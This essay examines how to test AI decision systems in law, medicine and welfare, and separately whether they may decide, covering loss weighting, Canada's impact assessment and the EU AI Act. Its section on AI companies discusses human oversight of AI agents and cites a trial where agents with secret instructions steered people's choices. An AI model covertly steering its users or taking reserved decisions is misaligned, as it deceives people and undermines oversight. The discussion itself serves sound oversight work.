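The legal scholar Eric Posner and his collaborators gave AI models and human judges the same legal problems. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports that when the question was which jurisdiction's law applied, the judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the law or the facts wrong, while the AI made no mistakes. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already considered in an experiment. The judges were slightly influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while GPT-4o followed the law regardless.

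If a correct decision is one that follows the rules, the AI did better. Posner doubts that this is the right standard. Law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. Nobody can count the models' errors without first settling what makes a decision correct.

Experts may also disagree about individual cases. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) evaluated AI Consult, a tool that advises clinicians. Doctors who reviewed the clinicians' work agreed only weakly on whether it contained an error. Their kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. The tool reduced treatment errors by 12.7% according to the doctors' ratings and by 21.5% according to GPT-4.1's.

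Agreement among AI graders doesn't remove the difficulty. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found that three AI graders agreed with each other far more than three human graders did, but not because they shared the humans' judgment. How well a model reasoned was also almost unrelated to whether it predicted the court's decision. Anyone testing an AI judge would therefore have to test its reasoning and its decisions separately.

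Wu and colleagues got much closer agreement, perhaps because they asked doctors about specific actions, such as ordering a particular blood test. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9, and an error counted as severe only if all three rated it severe. This rule keeps one unusually cautious doctor from raising the count, but the 2.9% figure therefore leaves out errors that only two of the three rated severe.

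### What each mistake costs

Suppose, as before, that the benefits office's program makes 150 wrongful denials and 250 wrongful grants in 10,000 claims. The table shows the total loss if a wrongful denial is as bad as a wrongful grant, five times as bad or twenty times as bad. The program passes if its loss is lower than the comparator's.

| Decision-maker | Wrongful denials | Wrongful grants | Equally bad | 5 times as bad | 20 times as bad |
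|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 150 | 250 | 400 | 1,000 | 3,250 |
| Average caseworkers | 300 | 200 | 500 (passes) | 1,700 (passes) | 6,200 (passes) |
| The best caseworkers | 170 | 130 | 300 (fails) | 980 (fails) | 3,530 (passes) |
| Existing process, with appeals | 110 | 350 | 460 (passes) | 900 (fails) | 2,550 (fails) |
| Caseworkers using the program | 120 | 180 | 300 (fails) | 780 (fails) | 2,580 (fails) |

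The program does better than the city's caseworkers but worse than the city's existing process, so a company selling it could truthfully cite the first result and a union the second.

Wu and colleagues had to weigh errors too. Their main score is

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of a system's recommendations that experts thought appropriate, and *R* is the share of all appropriate actions that it recommended. A system therefore can't score well by recommending everything or hardly anything. In calculating *P* and *R*, they weighted mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24, which they chose because small changes to it barely affected the ranking of the models. That is a good reason if the aim is to rank models. It doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one, which a hospital deciding how much harm to accept would need to know.

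### Unequal errors and rare disasters

A program can have a lower total loss and still treat some people much worse. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 claimants are seasonal workers. Caseworkers wrongly refuse 3% of seasonal workers and 3% of everyone else, 300 people in all. The program wrongly refuses 60 seasonal workers and 90 others. This halves the number of wrongful refusals but quadruples the rate for seasonal workers, from 3% to 12%. The office would notice only if it counted seasonal workers' results separately, and it would still have to choose a measure of fairness, as Amsterdam did for Smart Check.

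Rare disasters are harder to detect. If a system makes no catastrophic mistakes in *n* independent cases, its true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 3/*n*. RAND used the same reasoning to reach its figure of 275 million miles. An office that tested 2,000 old claims and found no catastrophic refusals could still face up to 15 in every 10,000 claims. Wu and colleagues' 100 cases could at best rule out rates above about 3%. They also tested 1,000 variants of those cases, but variants add less evidence than new cases because a model tends to perform similarly on all versions of a case. An office worried about evictions should deliberately test the program on claims where a mistake could cause one.

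### From the test to the workplace

Software that does well on old records may do badly in a new place. The healthcare company Epic said its tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. After hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool, outside researchers measured a score of 0.63.

People may also use good software badly. Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist doctors write treatment plans, some with a chatbot and some without. Those who used it did better, but they left out many of its good suggestions and still scored lower than many AI systems alone. If they had added everything the chatbot suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the plans they wrote or the chatbot's. A hospital that tested only the software would overestimate the quality of care its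 patients get.

Courts also never learn how someone would have behaved under a decision they didn't make. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, worked around this problem with a trial in Wisconsin. In randomly selected hearings, a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release the person on a signature or require cash bail.

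Suppose 70 of every 100 people would behave well if released on a signature. If the judge releases 55 of those 70 without the recommendation and 57 with it, the recommendation has prevented two needless demands for bail per 100 people. Nobody has to know that the number is 70, because random selection makes it about the same in both groups.

In the real trial, the recommendations didn't reduce the judge's errors. The algorithm alone would have made more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, and it tended to require bail from more people who would have behaved well. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the wider research and finds that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. The Wisconsin comparison counts a needless demand for bail and a missed offence as equally bad, so a county that feared violent crime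 much more than needless bail might judge the algorithm less harshly.

### Who may set the test?

A statistician can calculate every figure in the table of losses, but she can't calculate which column the office should use, because that depends on how much worse it is to leave a family without rent money than to pay someone who doesn't qualify. Claimants and taxpayers may disagree about this, and the company selling the program has an interest in the answer. Whoever chooses the column may determine whether the program passes, and needs to be entitled to choose it. This is the best reason to doubt that the capability and permissibility questions can be fully separated.

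The best reply is that a public body can state and approve these choices before anyone runs the test. The city council could debate in public how bad each error is, what to compare the AI with and which groups to check, leaving the testers only to measure. The Wisconsin algorithm worked somewhat like this, because its formula for recommendations included how much misbehaviour the local system would tolerate.

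Testers can also report results without choosing how bad each kind of error is. In the example, the program beats the best caseworkers if a wrongful denial is more than 6 times as bad as a wrongful grant, and beats the existing process if a wrongful denial is less than 2.5 times as bad, so no single ratio lets it beat both. A council could use these results to decide what to do.

Whether the program decides well depends on an earlier decision about how to judge it, and someone must be entitled to make that decision. But approving a test doesn't authorise the program to refuse claims. The council could set the standard for the test, see the program pass and still have caseworkers decide the claims.

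The reply is weaker when testers find something unexpected, such as Smart Check's bias against parents. They could take the finding back to the council, but by then everyone would know which choice would let the program pass.

### Would better models solve the problem?

Some systems might fail a fair test no matter how much their developers improved them. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that this is likely for a category of systems in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and an organisation uses the prediction to decide something about them. COMPAS belongs to this category, but the benefits office's program doesn't, because it estimates whether someone qualifies now.

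They imagine a state that abolishes its minimum driving age and instead licenses anyone who passes a driving test and whom a model rates as low-risk. Crashes fall at first. But the model relies on wealth and neighbourhood, so families move to richer areas to get their children licensed. Teenagers who pass the risk check also think they are safe drivers and take more chances.

Wang and colleagues identify seven recurring flaws. They examined eight real systems, including ones that predict job performance and loan repayment, and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in each. They don't think technical fixes can remove any of the flaws, though the last column of the table gives slightly more reason for hope.

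| Flaw | Example | Would a more accurate model cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions can lead to bad decisions | Setting higher bail can make reoffending more likely | No, someone has to test what the decision does |
| The model predicts a substitute for what matters | A health program predicted patients' costs instead of their needs | No, it would only predict the substitute better |
| The training data doesn't match the people judged | A bail tool overestimated risk in places with little violent reoffending | Often, if good local data exists |
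| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS did no better than people with little or no expertise | Partly, but some crimes are impulsive |
| Errors fall unequally on groups | COMPAS wrongly flagged more Black defendants | Partly, because fewer errors would leave smaller gaps |
| People can't effectively challenge decisions | Defendants couldn't correct the data COMPAS used | No, though fewer people would need to |
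| People adapt to the model | A proposed transplant score would have given kidney patients a reason to neglect their health | No, the incentive would remain |

Unequal errors are partly a mathematical problem. Equalising errors by one measure can make them less equal by another, as with Smart Check. Better models would reduce the problem, but only perfect predictions would remove it, and nobody expects to predict crime perfectly.

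Developers could address the first flaw by running experiments to measure the effects of their systems' decisions. Wang and colleagues point out that this could mean waiting years to see who repays a loan. A system that needed such trials everywhere would also no longer be quick and cheap to install.

Judges and loan officers have many of the same flaws as models, since they also make predictions and seldom learn what would have happened if they had decided differently. So a flaw is a reason to reject a model only if a realistic alternative has less of it. Wang and colleagues suggest alternatives such as simple published rules or a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard. They think developers should have to justify a system before anyone uses it, because critics have so far had to prove harm one system at a time.

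Wang and colleagues also connect performance to permission. They say that the public has accepted these systems because of claims that the systems are accurate, fair and efficient, so an organisation whose system doesn't live up to those claims is exceeding the power people gave it. On this view, good performance is necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient. In the abstract of their 2023 draft, they call such systems "presumptively illegitimate", while in their 2024 journal abstract they say that the systems fail on their own terms, which is closer to a claim about performance.

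### What a strong result justifies

Wu and colleagues' strong results give clinics a good reason to let generalist doctors consult AI when a specialist isn't available, and to find out why doctors ignore its good advice. The results also suggest that a patient who can't see any doctor might be better off with AI advice than with none.

Wu and colleagues warn against reading the scores as real-world rates, so the best system wouldn't necessarily severely harm 2.9% of real patients. One reason is that the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the system had implied it without stating it. The cases were written questions about outpatients, so the results may not apply to emergencies or to simple visits. Every model also did worse when the testers changed details that shouldn't have affected the advice.

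Even a perfect score wouldn't give an AI system the right to treat anyone. A patient could still refuse the treatment, and a regulator would have to decide whether software may prescribe drugs without a doctor. Posner has a similar reservation about close legal cases. He said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Either result in such a case would be legally defensible, so more accurate software wouldn't address his reservation.

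## Assessing whether a system may decide

To judge whether a system may decide, an evaluator needs different evidence from what she would use to test its accuracy, mostly statutes, committee minutes, refusal letters and appeal records. She can keep the accuracy result from influencing her answer by finishing this part before the test results arrive and writing only sentences she could defend without knowing the error rate. That would exclude a sentence such as "Claimants can't appeal, but the program is right 99% of the time."

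A system's permission to decide sometimes depends on how well it performs. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, for example, lets a minister authorise a car only if it passes a self-driving test. In such cases, the evaluator should record the condition and leave the testers to check whether the system meets it.

### What to check

The evaluator can establish some things as facts. Others are moral judgements, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

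| Subject | What an evaluator can establish | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Which statute or vote lets this body delegate this decision to software | Whether whoever gave the power was entitled to give it |
| Limits | Which cases, settings and dates the permission covers | Whether it covers too much |
| Responsibility | Who can change the decision, and what happens to her if it is wrong | Whether that is enough for the people affected |
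| Reasons | Whether a refusal letter gives the rule and the facts behind it | Whether claimants deserve a fuller explanation |
| Appeals | Who can reverse a decision, how long it takes and how often it happens | How much people may lose while they wait |
| Participation | Whom the office asked, when, and what it changed as a result | Whose views should count, and how much |
| Reserved decisions | Which decisions people must make, and whether the software has made any of them | Which decisions belong on the list |

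These checks would have exposed several failures in welfare. The officials behind Robodebt could not have named a provision that let them assume people earned the same amount every fortnight. The later Australian software that cancelled 964 people's payments had a legal basis when officials introduced it, but a yearly check of its limits would have shown that the law had changed from "must" to "may". In Amsterdam, the evaluator would have found that the city consulted benefit recipients, who told it to stop, and that the elected council never voted.

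Some of the facts are hard to establish from documents alone. If an office's reviewers reversed none of last year's 400 refusals on appeal, the program may have been right every time, or the reviewers may have had no time to read the files. The evaluator could find out by submitting a few invented appeals against obviously wrong refusals, such as a refusal for excess income when the claimant's payslip shows earnings below the limit.

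### Who should make the judgements

Two evaluators who agree that an appeal takes six weeks may still disagree about whether the office may leave someone without rent money for that long. They may also disagree about whether a refusal must come from a person, as Susienka thinks and Huq doubts. An evaluator who based the verdict on her own opinion would be settling a public dispute that nobody had chosen her to settle. She should explain the arguments for each answer and pass the question to a body that is accountable for its choice.

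For a benefits office, parliament or an elected committee should judge whether a system may decide, after hearing from claimants. Ben Green's two-stage process is similar, requiring the agency to justify the system in writing and then get public approval. Courts also have a role, because councillors can easily approve a burden that most of their voters will never bear. The company selling the system can supply facts but shouldn't make the judgements.

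A proper body can still judge badly. A committee might hold a careful public debate and then reserve the wrong decisions for humans. It should therefore publish its reasons and set a date to review the matter.

### Why a single score fails

A manager with several systems to compare might want one number for each. Suppose she gives performance a weight of 0.7 and permission a weight of 0.3, and sets the pass mark at 0.65. A system that scores 0.95 for performance and 0.1 for permission gets

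0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.665 + 0.03 = 0.695,

so it passes. It would have passed with no permission at all, since its performance alone is worth 0.665. The formula is equally generous in the other direction. A system with full permission and a performance score of only 0.5 gets exactly 0.65 and passes too.

Raising the pass mark doesn't help much. Any mark above 0.7 excludes systems with no permission, but at 0.8 a system with a perfect performance score could pass with a permission score of only a third. To ensure that every passing system scored at least 0.9 for permission, the manager would have to set the mark at 0.97. A fully authorised system would then need a performance score of about 0.96, which may be far stricter than anyone wanted.

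It is also unclear what a permission score of 0.1 would mean, since a program can't have a tenth of the legal power to refuse a claim. A score makes more sense for how well a letter explains a refusal, because that is a matter of degree.

Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, proposes a different kind of rule, called "Right-to-Act". Before a system acts, it has to meet every one of a set of required conditions, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ. Each condition is either met (1) or not (0), and the system may take action *a* only if

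*C*ᵢ(*a*) = 1 for every *i*.

Success on one condition can't make up for failure on another. Lavi proves that a weighted score can't guarantee that a passing action meets every condition. In the proof, an action fails one condition but does so well on everything else that its total still reaches the pass mark. This can happen whenever the other items carry enough weight to reach the mark by themselves, as performance does in the manager's formula. The manager could avoid the problem by scoring each condition as 0 or 1 and requiring full marks, but Lavi points out that this would be a weighted score in name only.

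In Lavi's example, an online platform's software is deciding whether to disable a user's account. Automated checks have repeatedly flagged the account, it resembles known abusive ones, it has a suspicious history, and the model's confidence score is very high. A weighted score would easily justify disabling it. But the software hasn't established whether someone hijacked the user's device or organised false reports against her. Under Lavi's rule, it therefore waits, asks for more information or passes the case to a person.

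The missing condition in this example is about evidence, so better software might meet it. Lavi's suggested conditions include both authority and sufficient evidence, so the rule doesn't separate permissibility from capability. Lavi also doesn't explain how to choose the conditions, which is the hardest part. But an evaluator can still use the rule's structure by setting separate pass marks for performance and permission and requiring a system to reach both.

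### What it costs to require both

A rule like this can prevent a lot of good. In the earlier example, the benefits office's program made 150 fewer wrongful denials than the caseworkers in 10,000 claims. If the office settles that many claims a year and the committee takes eight months to hold a vote, 100 more people will wrongly lose their aid than if the program had been used from the start, even if everyone knows how the vote will go. Someone who thinks good performance is enough for permission would say that a formality can't justify such serious harm.

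The more conditions a system must meet, the more likely evaluators are to block a deserving one by mistake. Suppose they wrongly fail a deserving system on each condition 5% of the time, and these mistakes are independent. They would then block about 14% of deserving systems with three conditions (1 − 0.95³) and about 30% with seven. An office should therefore have only a few absolute requirements and make them easy to check. Legal authority and a working appeal are good candidates. If a consultation could have been more thorough, the office should probably improve it rather than keep the program switched off.

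A failed condition also doesn't have to mean that the office gets no benefit from the program. Caseworkers could consult it while they wait for the vote. In the earlier example, caseworkers who used the program had a loss of 780, compared with 1,000 for the program alone, so claimants would lose nothing by waiting. (This assumes that the caseworkers still make up their own minds.)

If most of the caseworkers fell ill, waiting would do serious harm. Parliament could provide for this with an emergency power that expires after a few weeks. If it hasn't, an official who uses the program anyway should have to say openly that she is breaking the rule. A combined score would let her break it without anyone noticing.

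### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (last updated May 2026), the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about reducing it, worth up to 77. The score puts the system into one of four impact levels, and higher levels require stricter safeguards. The department must publish the results.

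The rules behind the questionnaire cover much of the checklist. The April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended, makes a senior official responsible for each system. It also requires departments to consult their lawyers from the start, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The head of the department must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV one. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to The Button Newsletter.

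The scoring is weaker than the rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a yes-or-no question about whether the project needs new policy or legal authority. The answer counts as one more risk item, so needing new authority doesn't stop the project unless the department's lawyers step in. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so a department that doesn't know how long a harmful decision would affect people gets the same risk points as one that knows the effects would be brief.

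A department that earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk gets 15% off its risk score. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 points available, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn 67, or 87%. Suppose its system has 90 of 169 risk points, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. The discount reduces the score to 76.5 points, or 45%. That is Level II, where the 2023 directive allows software to decide without direct human involvement. Careful work on privacy and data quality could therefore remove the department's duty to have a person decide.

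One published assessment, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, used an older version of the questionnaire. Officials have to recalculate people's employment insurance when new information comes in, normally about 300,000 times a year and over 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce its backlog, the department trained a model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the person's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, and planned to close the files where the model predicted no change. The department called this partial automation, although closing a file is a final decision unless somebody reopens it.

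The department had consulted no outside groups. The model couldn't give reasons, and its records didn't show who the authorised decision-maker was. The department earned no points for these answers, but the system still came out at Level I, which required no notice to claimants, no outside review and no special approval. Officials check closed files at random. They also recalculate a benefit if the claimant asks, but a claimant who never hears about the closed file is unlikely to ask.

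The department reported that the model identified "no change" claims correctly 90% of the time. If this means that one in ten files is closed wrongly, closing 100,000 files would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit, some of them underpaid.

Departments also fill in the form themselves. This department answered that its system connects to other IT systems, then answered in a later section that it connects to none. Outsiders can at least spot such contradictions because the answers are public.

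Canada's questionnaire gives weight to the drawbacks of blocking a system, since departments have to say what would happen if they didn't use it. But every answer they can choose, apart from "other", describes a worse or more expensive service. A department that would manage perfectly well without the system has to choose "other" and write that in.

### Europe's bans and impact assessments

The EU's AI Act comes closer to setting a separate standard for permission. Article 5 bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring, and most of its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, describes the banned practices as abusive and contrary to EU values and fundamental rights. A company can't defend a banned scoring system by showing that its scores are accurate.

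The amendment added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Better performance can make these systems more harmful, because the images they produce are more convincing.

Performance still matters in one respect. A company that sells a general image generator without intending this use breaks the law only if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images with it and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. To decide whether the company may sell its product, a regulator therefore has to test how well the safeguards work, but not how good the pictures are.

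According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), national authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but a country has to set up its authority before it can use them. Article 5 of the Act bans only a short list of practices. The benefits office's program isn't on it, but the office still needs a law that lets the program refuse claims.

Article 27 of the Act applies to many more systems. It requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers to assess how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* gives the original text, under which the assessment must describe

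- how the organisation will use the system,
- for how long and how often,
- which groups of people it is likely to affect,
- the specific risks of harm to them,
- how people will oversee the system, and
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The organisation then sends the results to the national authority. The assessment covers limits and complaints quite well, but it doesn't require the organisation to identify its legal authority to use the system, ask affected people what they think or conclude that it should go ahead. A benefits office could write that its program will probably cost many seasonal workers their rent money, send in the form and start using the program. This would satisfy Article 27, though other laws might stop the office. The form would still have some value, because the workers' lawyers could later use it to show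 that the office knew of the likely harm.

The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duty to carry out these assessments to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those that decide on benefits. Public authorities that start using a system before that date have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change its design. The amendment also lets organisations reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessments they already have to carry out.

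### Reserved decisions at AI companies

AI companies face the same question in their own research, much of which AI agents now do. By August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general request, while people supervise and approve the result. People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. In November, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research warned in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that companies may soon hand over some of these decisions too.

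Apollo wants an American government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set a standard for what companies disclose about this. Three of its proposals concern permission:

- Companies would list the decisions that they reserve for people, such as approving large training runs, putting a new model to work inside the company or shutting down AI agents.
- They would plant flawed proposals among those that AI agents submit for these decisions, and report how many the human approvers reject.
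- They would describe every case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision anyway.

The planted proposals test whether an approver signs whatever she receives. In one trial that Apollo cites, participants' AI agents had secret instructions to favour certain options, and the participants chose those options 86% of the time, though they might have chosen some of them anyway. American regulators already require similar tests in other fields. Airport screeners see images of fake weapons on their X-ray screens, and medical laboratories have to analyse samples whose correct results they don't know.

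The rejection figure could be misleading by itself, because an approver who rejected everything would catch every planted flaw. Companies should also report how often approvers reject sound proposals. Reserved decisions are rare, so a company can't plant many flawed ones. Approvers who caught ten out of ten might still miss as many as 26% of flawed proposals in the long run (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). Apollo accepts that reviewers who suspect a test may behave differently.

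Companies have a strong incentive to shorten their lists. Anthropic reports that Claude spends about 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for a person to respond, so removing the wait could make the sessions up to five times as fast. As AI agents speed up the rest of the work, the company loses more work each time a decision waits for a person. The benefits of faster research may be large, so the objection to requiring both passes applies here too. Publishing the list wouldn't remove the incentive, but outsiders would notice when a company took something off it.

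Apollo's three measures would show whether a company has limits and keeps to them, but not whether the limits are right or whether the company should be choosing them, given that the public may suffer if an AI agent approves the wrong model. Apollo partly addresses this by suggesting that policymakers could draw up a common list of consequential decisions. It also wants independent or government assessors to check what companies report.

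### A report in two parts

A benefits office could report the two answers separately in one document. Suppose the office has improved its program and wants it to decide monthly reapplications for help with rent, including refusals, while caseworkers hear appeals. Before any tests, the council decided in public that a wrongful denial is five times as bad as a wrongful grant, and that the program must do better than the existing process. The testers and the evaluator then worked separately.

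The testers ran the program on 10,000 past reapplications, with caseworkers hearing simulated appeals. There were 90 wrongful denials and 250 wrongful grants, for a loss of 90 × 5 + 250 = 700, compared with 900 for the existing process. The program wrongly denied 15 of the 500 seasonal workers, while the existing process had wrongly denied 20. The testers also ran the program on 600 extra claims in which a denial could lead to eviction. It wrongly denied none, so its true rate of such mistakes is probably below 0.5%.

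The evaluator found that national law lets the council's welfare committee delegate these decisions to software, but that the committee's resolution covers only grants. The head of the office answers for the program, and its refusal letters would give the rule and the figures behind each decision. Anyone who reports an eviction notice goes straight to a caseworker. Officers can reverse a refusal, but an appeal takes six weeks and the claimant gets no money in the meantime. A claimants' group had asked the committee to keep paying people during appeals. After reading these findings, the committee agreed that the office shouldn't let software cut off a claimant's rent money before a person has heard the claimant's appeal.

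| | Would it decide well? | May it decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Yes | No, because it may not refuse claims |
| Who gave it | The testers, using the council's standard | The welfare committee, using the evaluator's facts |
| What would change it | A loss above 900 per 10,000 claims in a quarterly check, wrongful refusals of more than 4% of seasonal workers, or new entitlement rules that the testers haven't covered | A public vote to extend the program's power to refusals, and a rule that payments continue during appeals |
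| What wouldn't change it | A vote by the committee | A lower error rate |
| Next review | In three months | In a year, or sooner if the law changes |

The committee has already allowed the program to grant claims, but the testers measured an arrangement in which it also refuses them. If the program only granted claims, caseworkers would decide the rest, and the testers would have to test that arrangement separately before the office adopted it.

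They would also have to repeat their test if the committee later allowed refusals and kept payments going during appeals. More people would probably appeal, including some who don't qualify, and the office would pay them for another six weeks. The program's loss could then rise above 700 even with the same software.
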